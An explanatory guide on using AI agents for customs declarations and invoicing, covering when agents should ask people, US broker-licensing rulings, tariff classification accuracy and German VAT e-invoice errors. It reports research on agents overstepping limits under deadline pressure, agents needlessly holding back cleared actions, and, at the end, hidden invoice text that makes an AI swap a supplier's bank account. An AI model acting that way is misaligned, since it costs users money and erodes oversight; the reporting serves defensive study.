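The agent should usually search the records briefly before it asks a person for a fact. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the old orders contain the missing detail, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance, because each failure makes it more likely that the detail isn't there.

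Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, use this calculation in a model where several purchasing agents share one busy manager. They find that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because it can keep working while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. In 864 simulated cases, their method for coordinating the agents cost on average 18% to 31% less than three standard rules. They assume that the manager's answers are always correct, which is optimistic.

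### Too many questions

Each trigger for stopping gives someone more requests to review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", where people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it shows them.

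Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one routine prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers caught it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

When the agent sees a 10% chance that the lamp code is wrong, asking a reviewer is worth $300 if the reviewer is certain to catch a mistake. If the reviewer catches only 5% of mistakes, the question is worth $15, half of what it costs to ask. Pointless questions lower the value of important ones by making the reviewer less likely to catch mistakes.

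A customs broker would probably do better than those testers, who were working in a test environment and had little to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated check, which it was about to turn on by default. But it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Cutting the number of prompts isn't enough, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved or denied each action. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

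The people who set rules saw fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 compared with 18, but blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved 66.8% of the actions that went too far. The sessions were too short to show much about fatigue. A more likely explanation is that "ask" only postpones the decision until the action is on the screen and looks helpful. A person who sets a limit instead, such as $30,000, makes that decision in advance.

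How often agents ask unnecessarily is less certain. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tested 30 model configurations on 106 workplace decisions, about half of which included evidence that cleared the action. The models wrongly held back 28.1% of the cleared actions and allowed 1.0% of the unsafe ones. At that rate, an agent that sends 100 routine invoices a month would hold about 28 of them for review, which would cost $840.

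In DelegationBench, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol chose to act in 54.8% of the cases where most of the students would have stopped, and it stopped in 19.4% of the cases where they would have acted. The scenarios probably explain much of the difference, because SteerBench-Work supplies signed proof that the action is in order, while DelegationBench often leaves permission vague. SteerBench-Work also tests only judgement, and models ask less often when they carry out the task, so its figure of 28.1% may overstate the rate for a working agent.

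Forcing an agent to ask something does not help either. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers for different kinds of users, reports that making GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question left task completion about the same (43.4% before, 42.1% after) and raised the average steps from 28 to 38.

The importer should also check that the reviews work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and watching for low-quality approvals. The importer can also test the reviews directly by switching off filing, putting a draft with a known error in the queue, and seeing whether anybody notices.

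### A message that a person can answer

Reviewers catch more violations when the request shows what is at stake. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only the invoice totals, but the agent builds a file from the full invoice rows and asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

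| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, linked in a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The gain from the last step may have been due to chance, since the estimated effect ranged from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best design, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, so a good message can't replace limits in the software.

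For the lamps, the agent's message to the customs broker might read as follows (the codes and their rules are invented):

> Could you choose the tariff code for 2,000 desk lamps by 3 p.m. on Thursday 21 January, replying "A", "B" or "neither" with a short reason? The mandate reserves this decision to you. The entry summary is due on Friday 22 January, and nobody has filed it yet. **Code A**, for metal lamps, carries 3% duty ($720), and **code B**, for lamps of other materials, carries 8% ($1,920). Page 2 of the supplier's data sheet lists a steel arm and a plastic base and shade, with steel making up 60% of the weight and 45% of the cost. I don't know whether weight or cost decides the material. Last quarter's entry used code A, but those lamps were all metal. If A is wrong, the company underpays $1,200 and may face a penalty, and if B is wrong, it overpays $1,200. Later shipments will use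 the same code. Your answer will change only the draft, and filing needs a separate approval of the finished document. If you don't reply by the deadline, I will leave the draft unfiled and call your deputy.

The broker has to choose between A and B, which is harder to do without thinking than answering "OK to proceed?" The message also leaves out the agent's preference, because a busy reader might simply accept it. If the importer wants a recommendation, it should come after the evidence.

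### Silence is not consent

If nobody replies, the agent does not have permission to proceed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval systems already in use as working this way, with the agent pausing before a consequential action and resuming only on "an explicit, recorded decision". An agent that writes "I will file at 5 p.m. unless you object" would count silence as approval, even if the person was on holiday or the message went to spam.

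Deadlines make this rule hard to keep. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated building-permit assistant under pressure from an approaching occupancy date. The assistant closed the permit while a fire-safety reinspection was still pending and without the supervisor's confirmation. Across the 12 models tested, agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs on average. Explicit warnings about authority and safety lowered the rate for most kinds of risk, so the rule about silence belongs in the agent's instructions as well as in the mandate.

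A person can decide in advance. If the broker writes "if you can't reach me by Thursday, use B in the draft", the agent can follow that instruction for that one entry. It can't treat a long run of past approvals as an instruction. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time, so fifty approvals in a row may reflect fatigue rather than trust. If the broker replies "Thanks, looks fine" without choosing between A and B, the agent has to ask again.

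Waiting for an answer can make the entry summary late, which causes its own problems. The agent can avoid most of the delay by asking as soon as it sees the problem. The data sheet mentioned the plastic base, so the agent could have sent the question the day it read the sheet and filled in the rest of the form while it waited.

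## Preparing and filing a customs declaration

While the customs broker chooses between code A and code B, the lamp agent can get the rest of the entry ready. For goods that come by sea, a US import goes roughly like this:

1. A new importer registers with CBP on Form 5106, the importer identity form.
2. If a broker will file, the importer signs a power of attorney, which authorises the broker to act in its name.
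3. Before the carrier loads the lamps abroad, the importer or broker sends a security filing that includes a six-digit tariff code.
4. Someone picks the relevant facts out of the invoice, the packing list and the bill of lading (the carrier's receipt for the goods).
5. Someone decides the full ten-digit code, the customs value and the country of origin.
6. The importer or broker certifies and sends the entry, customs releases the lamps, and the entry summary follows with the estimated duty.

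The importer of record is responsible to customs for all three decisions in step 5, even if another person or an AI agent made them. The importer of record is normally the buyer or owner, but a licensed broker can take the role. Under section 1485 of the U.S. Code, a broker that does so can avoid liability for any later increase in duty by naming the actual owner at the time of entry and, within 90 days, producing the owner's promise to pay.

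### What counts as reasonable care

Section 1484 requires reasonable care but does not define it, and the question of whether an importer took reasonable care usually comes up after something has gone wrong. In a negligence case under section 1592 of the U.S. Code, the government has to prove the false statement or omission, and the importer then has to prove that it was not negligent.

CBP ruling H290535, *Customs business and broker rules* (2022), lists some of the evidence that can help an importer: asking customs for a ruling, consulting a broker, customs consultant, accountant or lawyer, or using its own staff if they know customs law. The list goes back to a 1993 congressional report and does not include software. Consulting an expert is not an automatic defence, and CBP's checklist includes whether the importer gave the expert complete and accurate information. If the agent's message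 to the broker had left out the plastic base, the broker's answer would have been of little use.

In H290535, Hampton Products, which sells packaged hardware to large retailers, had been telling customers which eight- and ten-digit codes to use when they imported its goods, with a disclaimer that the codes were advisory. CBP decided that Hampton was doing a broker's work without a licence, and that customers could not show reasonable care merely by relying on its codes. So if the lamp supplier prints a ten-digit US code on its invoice, the agent can use it as a starting point, but the importer still needs its own reasons for the code.

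### The broker's licence and the power of attorney

The U.S. Code's *Customs brokers* section, 1641, allows only a licensed broker to conduct "customs business" for someone else. That business includes classifying and valuing goods, paying duty, and preparing documents for filing, "whether or not signed or filed by the preparer".

The eCFR's *Part 111—Customs Brokers* requires an individual to have US citizenship, good character and a score of at least 75% on an exam to get a customs broker's licence. A company needs at least one licensed officer. An AI agent can't qualify under either rule.

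The broker has to sign the power of attorney directly with the importer, not through a freight forwarder or other third party. The lamp agent can fill in the company's details, but an officer should sign. The broker must also attach a warning that paying the broker does not free the importer from its debt if the broker fails to pay customs. (The importer can instead give the broker a separate check made out to CBP.)

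A power of attorney can cover all of an importer's customs business, which is much more than the lamp agent is allowed to handle. If the agent emails the broker "please file", the broker may reasonably take this as the importer's instruction. The importer should tell the broker in writing who can approve a filing and that the agent can't.

Brokers must exercise "responsible supervision and control" over their work. Under the eCFR rules, CBP can look at staff training, written instructions, the share of filings that customs rejects, access to the current tariff, and how often a licensed broker audits the work. The rules were plainly written with human employees in mind, but most of these factors also apply to software. However, a low rejection rate is weak evidence that the tariff codes are right.

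A broker that knows of a client's error must promptly tell the client and advise on how to correct it. If the broker's AI agent notices that an old entry used the wrong code and records this in a log nobody reads, CBP could argue that the broker knew. The broker should send such findings to a licensed person, since a violation can lead to a penalty of up to $30,000 or the loss of its licence.

### Three rulings on who may prepare an entry

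CBP applied the definition of customs business to an AI product in ruling HQ H350722, dated 16 January 2026. The product's owner was a foreign company without a broker's licence that ran an online platform for importers. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes four services, which CBP treated differently. The last two columns of the table are inferences from the rules, since CBP did not rule on either kind of agent.

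| Service | CBP's answer for the unlicensed platform | An importer's own agent | A licensed broker's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting importers with brokers | Allowed, but the platform may not stand between them when they sign a power of attorney | May send papers to the broker | May receive papers from clients |
| Extracting entry data from shipping papers | Needs a licence | May do this for the importer's goods | May do this under supervision |
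| Suggesting a six-digit code | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Suggesting an eight- or ten-digit code for goods that a customer will import | Needs a licence | May draft a code for the importer's goods | May draft a code under supervision |
| Submitting Form 5106 for an importer | Needs a licence | May prepare the importer's own form | May prepare a client's form under supervision |

CBP allowed the connection service because the company did not decide what information went to the broker or to customs. CBP was still concerned that the platform's chat function could expose confidential client records to the company. The fees could also be a problem, because an unlicensed firm may not take a share of what a broker earns on an entry.

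Data extraction was different because the platform chose which details belonged in the entry. An invoice might show a price before discount, a price after discount and a deposit, and picking one of them is part of preparing the declaration, whether a person or a program does it. Diaz and Pirson (2026), of Diaz Trade Law, add that the company could not have avoided the problem by renting the tool from another unlicensed firm.

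This reasoning is older than language models. In H068278, *Definition of "Customs Business"* (2009), an unlicensed service bureau in Buffalo planned to supply software that took an exporter's data and created the entry. The US broker would only have to file it. In another version, a contractor would scan the invoices with text-recognition software. CBP decided that both were customs business. (In a different case, CBP distinguished a company that mined data but did not use it to prepare customs documents.)

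In H326926, *Use of an Unlicensed Data Entry Company* (2023), a licensed broker wanted an offshore company's staff to read shipping papers and type the data into the broker's filing system. CBP refused to allow this, even though the staff could not transmit anything and the broker would audit and correct their work before filing. An AI product's promise that "a licensed broker reviews every entry" therefore does not make it acceptable for an unlicensed firm to prepare the entries.

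CBP treats providing a tariff code as customs business only if the code goes beyond six digits. The first six digits come from the Harmonized System, which most of the world shares, and each country adds its own digits after them. According to CBP ruling H290535, providing a six-digit code is not customs business because the code is "insufficient for entry".

Accounts of the 2026 ruling differ on whether a disclaimer helps with longer codes. Finn (2026), in *CBP Ruling Clarifies Customs Business, Addresses AI*, writes that a tool may be permissible if it gives general guidance, runs separately from broker services and has a meaningful disclaimer. According to Green Worldwide's *CBP Defines Limits of Unlicensed Digital Platforms in Ruling HQ H350722* (2026), disclaimers make no difference. The two accounts probably describe different situations. In H290535, CBP accepted that a disclaimer could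 work for a general reference database, but not for a code for specific goods that a customer was about to import.

Finn also reports that this was the first time CBP had explicitly required a licence to submit Form 5106 on someone else's behalf. An agent that registers new importers during sign-up is therefore doing a broker's work before any goods have moved.

### What follows for an importer and for a broker

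An importer doing customs business solely on its own account needs no licence, so it can prepare and file its own entries without a broker. It can presumably use software to do so, as long as an authorised person certifies the result. Diaz and Pirson therefore go too far when they conclude from H350722, which concerns an unlicensed firm acting for others, that AI "cannot replace U.S. brokers".

It is harder to say who prepares the entry when an importer rents its agent. In 2009 CBP found that the bureau, "as the provider of the software", prepared the entry from data the importer supplied. That finding weighs against the view that a rented agent is the importer's tool, like a spreadsheet, and that the importer therefore prepares the entry. A company that sells a finished "customs entry agent", with its own rules for what goes in each field, looks a lot like that bureau. The vendor of a general-purpose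 model that the importer has set up with its own instructions looks less like it, and CBP has allowed unlicensed firms to supply filing software. These rulings do not settle where a rented AI agent falls. An importer that wants certainty can ask CBP. The vendor also has good reason to ask, because intentional unlicensed work carries a penalty of up to $10,000 per transaction.

Within a corporate group, a related company may help an importer take reasonable care without a broker's licence, but this exemption for "corporate compliance activity" does not cover preparing or filing the documents. If a group's service company uses one AI agent to prepare or file declarations for five importing subsidiaries, it may therefore need a licence, even though no outsider is involved.

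A licensed broker can use an agent more freely, because it may prepare entries for clients. The safest arrangement is for the broker to run the agent itself and have licensed staff set its instructions and audit its work. If an outside vendor controls the agent, the objections in H326926 apply again. The vendor may be choosing entry data, using a filing system it has no right to access, and seeing client records without the clients' written permission.

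Customs business must also take place within the US customs territory. CBP applied that rule to offshore workers, but it is unclear how it would apply to a US broker whose model runs on a server in Ireland.

### How accurately language models classify goods

In published tests, agents fall far short of choosing the right code nearly every time, so the licensing rules matter more than they otherwise would. None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, however.

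| Test data | System | Right at six digits | Right at ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 US customs rulings (2025) | GPT-5-Thinking | 55.5% | 25.0% |
| Same | ATLAS, a Llama model trained on rulings | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| 632 products from an online marketplace (2025) | GPT-5 with product images | 60.0% | 29.3% |
| Same | GPT-5 agent with images and web search | 62.4% | 46.8% |
| Same (2026) | Fixed workflow with Qwen3.6-plus | 64.2% | Not reported |
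| Cargo descriptions from a container terminal (2026) | Best small model without special training | 31.5% | Not tested |

Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025), in *ATLAS*, built the first test from CBP's online database of rulings. They had GPT-4o-mini read each ruling, including the correct code, and write the product description an importer might have supplied. This probably made the task easier than ordinary work in one way, because a description based on a ruling tends to contain the facts customs thought decisive, which real invoices often leave out. The task was harder in another way, because importers usually ask for rulings on difficult products, and the data doesn't include ordinary products that nobody asked about.

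*HSCodeComp* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) used noisy product pages, which are closer to what an agent sees. Two experts classified each product, a senior expert settled disagreements, and the researchers dropped products where neither expert's code was valid. The paper reports that human experts were 95.0% accurate. The best agent's ten-digit accuracy was 46.8%, and it fell to 43.8% when the agent was given written decision rules, so a business should not assume that pasting the tariff rules into an agent's instructions will help.

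The table also shows that giving GPT-5 web search and other tools raised its accuracy on the marketplace products by more than 17 points at ten digits, but by only about 2 points at six. About 70% of the best agent's errors in HSCodeComp were already present at six digits. Training can help with these digits when a model starts out weak. Yuvraj and Devarakonda raised their Llama model's six-digit accuracy from 20.7% to 57.5%, roughly level with GPT-5-Thinking. CBP's rule that an unlicensed tool may suggest six digits makes sense for licensing, but those digits still need careful checking for accuracy, because a broker who starts from the wrong six can't fix the code by choosing the remaining four carefully.

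*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the first six digits are difficult to get right. A model may identify the material correctly but ignore a rule that gives priority to another characteristic. For example, plastic filament for a 3D printer may consist of polylactic acid, which has its own code. But the notes to the plastics chapter give priority to the product's form, so the filament belongs with plastic monofilaments, even if a model can fluently explain why it chose the polymer code.

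The system follows a fixed series of steps. It extracts the product's attributes, retrieves about 40 possible headings (the first four digits of the code), and narrows them to ten. It then reads the legal notes, keeps three headings, and looks for the six-digit code. Its first choice was right 64.2% of the time, and the right code was among its top three 78.3% of the time, so it is more useful for preparing a shortlist than for filing.

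Zhang and colleagues also reviewed 226 cases where their system disagreed with the benchmark and concluded that some of the benchmark's codes may be wrong. They were judging their own system's mistakes, so their conclusion needs an independent check. If they are right, all scores on the benchmark are a little uncertain.

Small models also make the more basic mistake of inventing codes that don't exist. Kim, Park and colleagues prevented this in *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction* (2026) by letting a model choose only digits that continue a valid code. This is worth doing in any agent, but it removes a useful warning sign, because every wrong answer will then look plausible.

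None of these tests lets the agent ask the supplier what the base is made of. They also count every wrong code equally, whether it doubles the duty or leaves it unchanged. A ten-digit code may not determine the duty, because temporary measures in the last chapters of the US tariff can add to the duty and change often. Current models are much better than GPT-5 at long tasks and may do far better on classification. An importer should test its agent on its own past entries, starting with ones a broker has checked.

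### Choosing the code for the lamps

The agent's first job is to collect facts about the lamps. It needs to know what each part is made of, the weight and cost of each material, what kind of bulb the lamp takes, and whether anything else comes in the box. The real US tariff separates desk lamps by light source and material, so a product name like "Modern Desk Lamp" is not enough. (Codes A and B are still invented.)

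Next, the agent applies the general rules for the Harmonized System in order, starting with the wording of the headings and the notes to each section and chapter. If a note defines "metal lamp", the agent uses that definition. If the lamp could fall under two descriptions, the agent normally chooses the more specific one. If that doesn't settle it and the article is made of several materials, the agent looks at which part gives the article its "essential character". It then chooses a subheading in the same way.

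The agent asked the broker whether weight or cost decides the material. Neither is automatically decisive under the essential-character test. The World Customs Organization's explanatory notes mention bulk, weight, value and the part's role in using the article, without ranking them. This lamp would be classified as steel by weight and as plastic by cost.

The agent then searches CBP's past rulings for similar lamps. A ruling on an all-steel lamp with a plastic switch would not help much, but one on a lamp with a steel arm and a plastic base and shade might. The agent should record how that lamp differs from the one being declared and check that CBP has not revoked the ruling. It may not find a related ruling. Yang and colleagues' experts very rarely found one when they classified marketplace products.

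The agent now has the facts and two defensible readings, so it stops here and leaves the choice to the broker. Suppose the broker picks B. The record might read (the reasoning and the ruling are invented):

> The goods are 2,000 desk lamps with a steel arm, a plastic base and shade, and a built-in LED, as described on page 2 of the supplier's data sheet. On 21 January 2027, the customs broker chose code B, which has a duty rate of 8%, or $1,920 on $24,000. No chapter note defines the material, but the plastic base holds the lamp up, the plastic shade directs the light, and plastic accounts for 55% of the cost. One past ruling reached the same result for a similar lamp with a heavier base. Code A was rejected because the steel arm, although it is 60% of the weight, only connects the other two parts. The classification needs checking again if the supplier changes a material, CBP revokes the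 ruling, or the tariff changes.

Whoever reviews the record should open the quoted notes and the ruling. Zhang and colleagues point out that a code can be right even when the cited rule doesn't support it. The mistake does no harm on this entry, but the agent may apply the same bad reasoning to the next product.

For twelve shipments, the importer could also ask CBP for a binding ruling. The request has to describe the lamps accurately, because the ruling does not bind CBP if the facts differ.

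### Penalties on $1,200 of lost duty

If the importer had filed under code A when B was correct, it could owe a penalty on top of the missing $1,200. The maximum penalty under section 1592 depends on how blameworthy the importer was. The table is based on an assumed "domestic value" of $40,000, which is what the lamps are worth in the United States.

| Level of fault | Maximum penalty when $1,200 of duty is lost | Maximum penalty when a false statement did not affect the duty |
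|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $2,400 (twice the lost duty) | $4,800 (20% of the dutiable value) |
| Gross negligence | $4,800 (four times the lost duty) | $9,600 (40% of the dutiable value) |
| Fraud | $40,000 (the domestic value) | $40,000 (the domestic value) |

If the agent guessed a code and nobody checked it, that would probably be negligence. If the importer had seen the agent guess before and kept letting it choose codes, CBP could argue for gross negligence. If a manager knew that code B was right and told the agent to use A, that would be fraud, and the agent's log would be evidence of it.

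A mistake that doesn't change the duty owed can carry a higher maximum penalty than one that costs the government money. If the agent enters "Vietnam" for lamps made in China and the duty is the same, the maximum penalty for negligence is $4,800 instead of $2,400. An importer should not let its agent skip the origin check just because the rate would not change.

Section 1592 excuses mistakes of fact on the same terms as clerical errors. If the supplier's data sheet had falsely described the base as steel, the importer would have a good argument for a mistake of fact. Misunderstanding the essential-character test is a mistake about the law, so the exception would probably not cover it.

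Before CBP claims a penalty above $1,000 on a commercial import, it normally has to send a notice stating the alleged facts, the level of fault, the lost duty and the proposed penalty. The importer can respond orally and in writing. If the case reaches the Court of International Trade, the government has to prove gross negligence, and it needs "clear and convincing evidence" to prove fraud. But the importer has to disprove negligence, which is the practical reason for keeping a record like the one above.

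### Correcting the entry and telling customs

If the importer discovers the mistake early enough, it can send a post-summary correction with code B and pay the $1,200. It can separately limit the penalty by making a prior disclosure, which means telling CBP about the violation before a formal investigation begins, or without knowing that one has begun. It must pay the missing duty with the disclosure or within 30 days after CBP notifies it of the amount.

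For negligence or gross negligence, a valid disclosure reduces the maximum penalty to interest on the unpaid duty from the date of liquidation. At a hypothetical rate of 7%, one year of interest on $1,200 is $84. For fraud, a valid disclosure reduces the maximum penalty from $40,000 to $1,200, in addition to the duty.

An importer may not know that its time to disclose a violation has run out. A formal investigation begins on the date CBP records in writing that it found facts suggesting a possible violation, and nobody has to tell the importer. If the investigation had already begun when the importer disclosed the violation, the importer has to prove that it did not know about the investigation. So when the agent finds a wrong code in an old entry, it should alert the officer or broker the same day and list every other entry that used the code. It shouldn't quietly send a correction, because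 Section 1592 requires disclosure of "the circumstances of a violation", and a corrected code alone may not explain them.

An importer can also file before a figure is final. Section 1484 of the U.S. Code lets it flag certain parts of an entry for "reconciliation" and supply the final information within 21 months. CBP decides which parts qualify, and the importer has to provide security. This could work for the $1,500 charge that may be for a mould, if nobody can establish its purpose before the deadline. The importer has to declare the reconciliation when it files the entry summary, unless CBP allows it later, so the agent needs to raise the question early.

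### How the EU divides responsibility

The EU's 2013 customs code makes the declarant responsible for the declaration and for the customs debt. It allows an importer to use a direct or an indirect representative. A direct representative acts in the importer's name, so the importer is the declarant. An indirect representative acts in its own name on the importer's behalf, so the representative is the declarant, and both it and the importer owe the duty.

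Suppose the lamps go to Germany and a wrong code leaves €1,200 unpaid. With a direct representative, customs would normally claim the money from the importer. With an indirect representative, customs could claim the full amount from either the importer or the representative. An indirect representative therefore has a strong reason to check a client's AI-generated codes before filing them.

The declaration shows the type of representation as a single digit, 2 for direct and 3 for indirect. An AI agent that copies this digit from an old template can misstate who owes the duty. A firm counts as acting for itself if it doesn't state that it represents someone, or if it has no authority to represent them. The representative has to be a person or company, so an AI agent can't act as the representative.

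The 2013 code has no EU-wide equivalent of the US broker's licence. Member states can set their own conditions for representatives, and they set their own penalties. The 2026 code is replacing these rules in stages, so a business has to check which text applies on the date it files.

### How widely businesses use filing agents

Businesses can already get software that reads shipping papers and suggests codes, and the platform in H350722 did both. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work for Chinese customs, call their classifier "production-grade" but don't say how many people use it or how many declarations it has processed. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier project that used codes from Gemini 2.5 to predict how long containers would stay at a terminal, where a wrong code leads to extra crane movements rather than a customs penalty.

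None of these sources describes an agent that files entries without a person. The 2026 Asia-Pacific survey that put AI adoption in trade facilitation below 15% also suggests such agents are rare. There may be more than the published evidence shows, since an importer that let software certify its entries would have little reason to advertise it.

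## Issuing, checking and paying an invoice

Once the lamps have cleared customs, the importer has to pay its supplier and bill the shops it supplies. An agent can help with both, but "handle the invoices" covers three different acts. When a business issues an invoice, it demands money from a customer and states the tax on the sale. When it accepts one, it agrees that the goods arrived and the amount is right. When it pays one, it sends money that can be very hard to recover if it goes to the wrong account.

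The importer's mandate lets the agent issue and check invoices but leaves payment to a finance officer. Accepting an invoice and paying it need separate authority because they depend on different facts. An invoice can list the lamps, the price and the tax correctly but give a thief's bank account number.

### Invoices as data files

A structured invoice is a data file that software can process without reading a page. In the EU, the standard EN 16931 defines its fields and the rules that connect them. The files use XML, a text format that labels each value. Germany's XRechnung format contains only this data, so a person needs a viewer to read it easily. ZUGFeRD, another German format, combines the XML data and a readable PDF in one file.

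In January 2025, Germany began requiring businesses to be able to receive structured invoices from other German businesses. Sellers whose turnover in the previous year was above €800,000 must issue them from 1 January 2027, and most others from 1 January 2028, with exceptions such as invoices up to €250. For sales between businesses in different EU countries, structured invoices become mandatory on 1 July 2030, according to *E-Rechnung im Umsatzsteuerrecht* (2026), a guide from the Austrian chamber of commerce (WKO).

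Germany's finance ministry, the BMF, set out how tax offices should treat these files in its letter *Einführung der obligatorischen elektronischen Rechnung bei Umsätzen zwischen inländischen Unternehmern* of 15 October 2025. The letter binds tax offices but not courts, though it is the best guide to what an inspector will accept.

Some of its rules disallow practices that an agent might pick up from old PDF invoices. The structured data must contain everything that VAT law requires on an invoice. A link or a description such as "see attached delivery note" isn't enough. A PDF invoice may state in words that the delivery date is the same as the invoice date, but a structured invoice needs the date in its proper field. Two reduced versions of ZUGFeRD, MINIMUM and BASIC-WL, don't qualify, so an agent can't assume that every ZUGFeRD file does.

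If a software company issues invoices in the seller's name, the seller has to make sure that company follows the formal rules. The same duty therefore applies when a seller rents an invoicing agent from a vendor.

### Format errors, rule errors and content errors

The BMF distinguishes three kinds of error. A format error breaks the technical rules for the file. A business-rule error means the file is readable but its values are incomplete or contradict one another. A content error means a detail that VAT law requires is wrong or missing, and it may also break a business rule.

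| Error | Would validation find it? | Effect on German VAT |
|---|---|---|
| The file doesn't follow a permitted XML format | Yes | The file counts as an ordinary electronic invoice, like a PDF. If the law required a structured one, the buyer in principle can't deduct the VAT, though complete and correct contents will usually save the deduction |
| The "Buyer reference" field is empty | Yes, where the format requires the field | None |
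| The tax amount doesn't match the tax rate | Yes | The invoice is not in order |
| The tax rate is wrong, but the sums agree | Possibly not | The invoice is not in order |

An invoice can therefore fail a check without any effect on VAT, or pass and still have the wrong tax. An agent that treats every failure alike will bother suppliers about reference fields and pay invoices with the wrong VAT rate.

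The BMF lets a business that takes ordinary commercial care rely on a suitable validator's result for format and business rules, and suggests keeping the validation report as proof. The buyer must still check that the invoice is complete and correct.

### A tax rate that passes every check

Suppose a German wholesaler sells a shop books for €10,000 plus VAT. Books carry the reduced rate of 7%, so the tax should be €700 and the total €10,700. The wholesaler's agent mostly invoices lamps, and it applies the standard rate of 19%, which makes the tax €1,900 and the total €11,900. The file can still pass validation, because 19% is a real VAT rate and the arithmetic is correct.

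The seller owes the tax office the whole €1,900 until it corrects the invoice. Under section 14c of the German VAT Act, a business owes any tax it shows in excess of the correct amount, as steuerprofis' *Steuerausweis, fehlerhafter* (2025) explains. The seller can't defend itself by proving that the shop never reclaimed the money. According to the BMF's earlier letter *Ausweis einer falschen Steuer in Rechnungen an Endverbraucher* (2024), the liability arises whether or not anyone has made a deduction. (The letter deals with an exception for invoices to consumers, which would not help here.)

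The shop can normally deduct only the €700 that the law required. If its agent copies €1,900 into the VAT return, the shop has claimed €1,200 too much. If the agent claims the right amount but pays the invoice in full, the shop is out €1,200 until the seller refunds it. The tax office should have kept nothing from this sale, collecting €700 from the seller and giving €700 back to the shop. Instead it keeps €1,200, and both businesses may fail to notice for years.

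An agent also needs the contract to work out the right figure. If the two businesses had agreed on a fixed price of €11,900 including tax, the tax at 7% would be €778.50 (11,900 × 7 ÷ 107).

The importer's mandate lets only a person decide the tax rate. That person can assign a rate to each product once, so the agent can look it up instead of asking about every invoice. A buyer's agent can keep a similar list for what the business usually buys, and stop when an invoice has a different rate.

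### One file with two amounts

Suppose a German hotel orders 250 lamps at €20 each, for a total of €5,950 (€5,000 plus €950 of VAT). The supplier sends a hybrid invoice. The PDF page shows those figures, but the XML lists 400 lamps, for a total of €9,520 (€8,000 plus €1,520 of VAT). The manager checks the page and approves the invoice, but the accounting software reads the XML, so the hotel pays €3,570 too much.

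For VAT, the structured data take precedence over the image, so the invoice that counts is the one for €9,520, which the manager never saw. It shows €570 more tax than is due on the sale of 250 lamps, and the supplier owes that €570 until it corrects the invoice. The hotel can deduct tax only on the basis of the structured data, and normally only the €950 actually due.

The PDF page can cause trouble of its own. If its tax details differ from the XML, the BMF treats the page as possibly a second invoice, and the tax office has to check whether the supplier owes the tax on that one too. Germany's highest tax court, the Bundesfinanzhof, in *Zu den Anforderungen an eine Rechnung im Sinne des § 14c* (2025), held that a document is enough of an invoice for one form of this liability if it has an issuer, a supposed customer, a description, a price and separately shown VAT. Almost any invoice page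 has all of these. (So may a "preview" that an agent emails to a customer, which is a good reason to leave the VAT line off previews.)

If instead the XML had the right figures and the page showed €9,520, the software would pay the right amount. But the supplier could still face a claim for the €1,520 of tax shown on the page, and somebody at the hotel might later see the page and pay the €3,570 that appeared to be unpaid.

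The rule about structured data determines only which figures count for VAT. The hotel still owes €5,950 under its contract, whatever the XML contains.

The two layers can differ because of fraud or a software fault, for example if the supplier's program builds the page from a saved draft and the XML from the live order. Inspectors accept small technical differences, such as rounding or a shortened description. The danger for an agent is that it reads one layer while the payment software reads the other, and so approves a different invoice from the one the business pays.

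### Changed bank details

In the most familiar kind of invoice fraud, a thief gets into a supplier's email account, or imitates it, and writes that the supplier has changed banks. The thief does not attack the software, and the invoice that follows may be genuine apart from the account number.

Validation cannot detect a thief's account number on an invoice, because a validator has no record of which account belongs to the supplier. German VAT law does not require invoices to include bank details, so the thief's number is not a content error as the BMF defines it. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number, but the payer can still make the payment after a mismatch warning.

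The agent should compare the bank account on the invoice with the one in the business's supplier record, and never update that record from an invoice or an email. If the accounts differ, the finance officer has to confirm the change by calling a phone number already on file, because a number on the new invoice may well belong to a fraudster.

### Instructions inside invoices

An AI agent gives the thief a second way to divert a payment. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, describes a hypothetical invoice with hidden text that makes an AI assistant replace the supplier's account number with the attacker's. The proposed defences include marking the invoice as untrusted, instructing the model to be suspicious, giving the agent read-only access, and requiring a person to confirm bank accounts. The last two are more reliable because they still work even if the model follows the hidden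 text.

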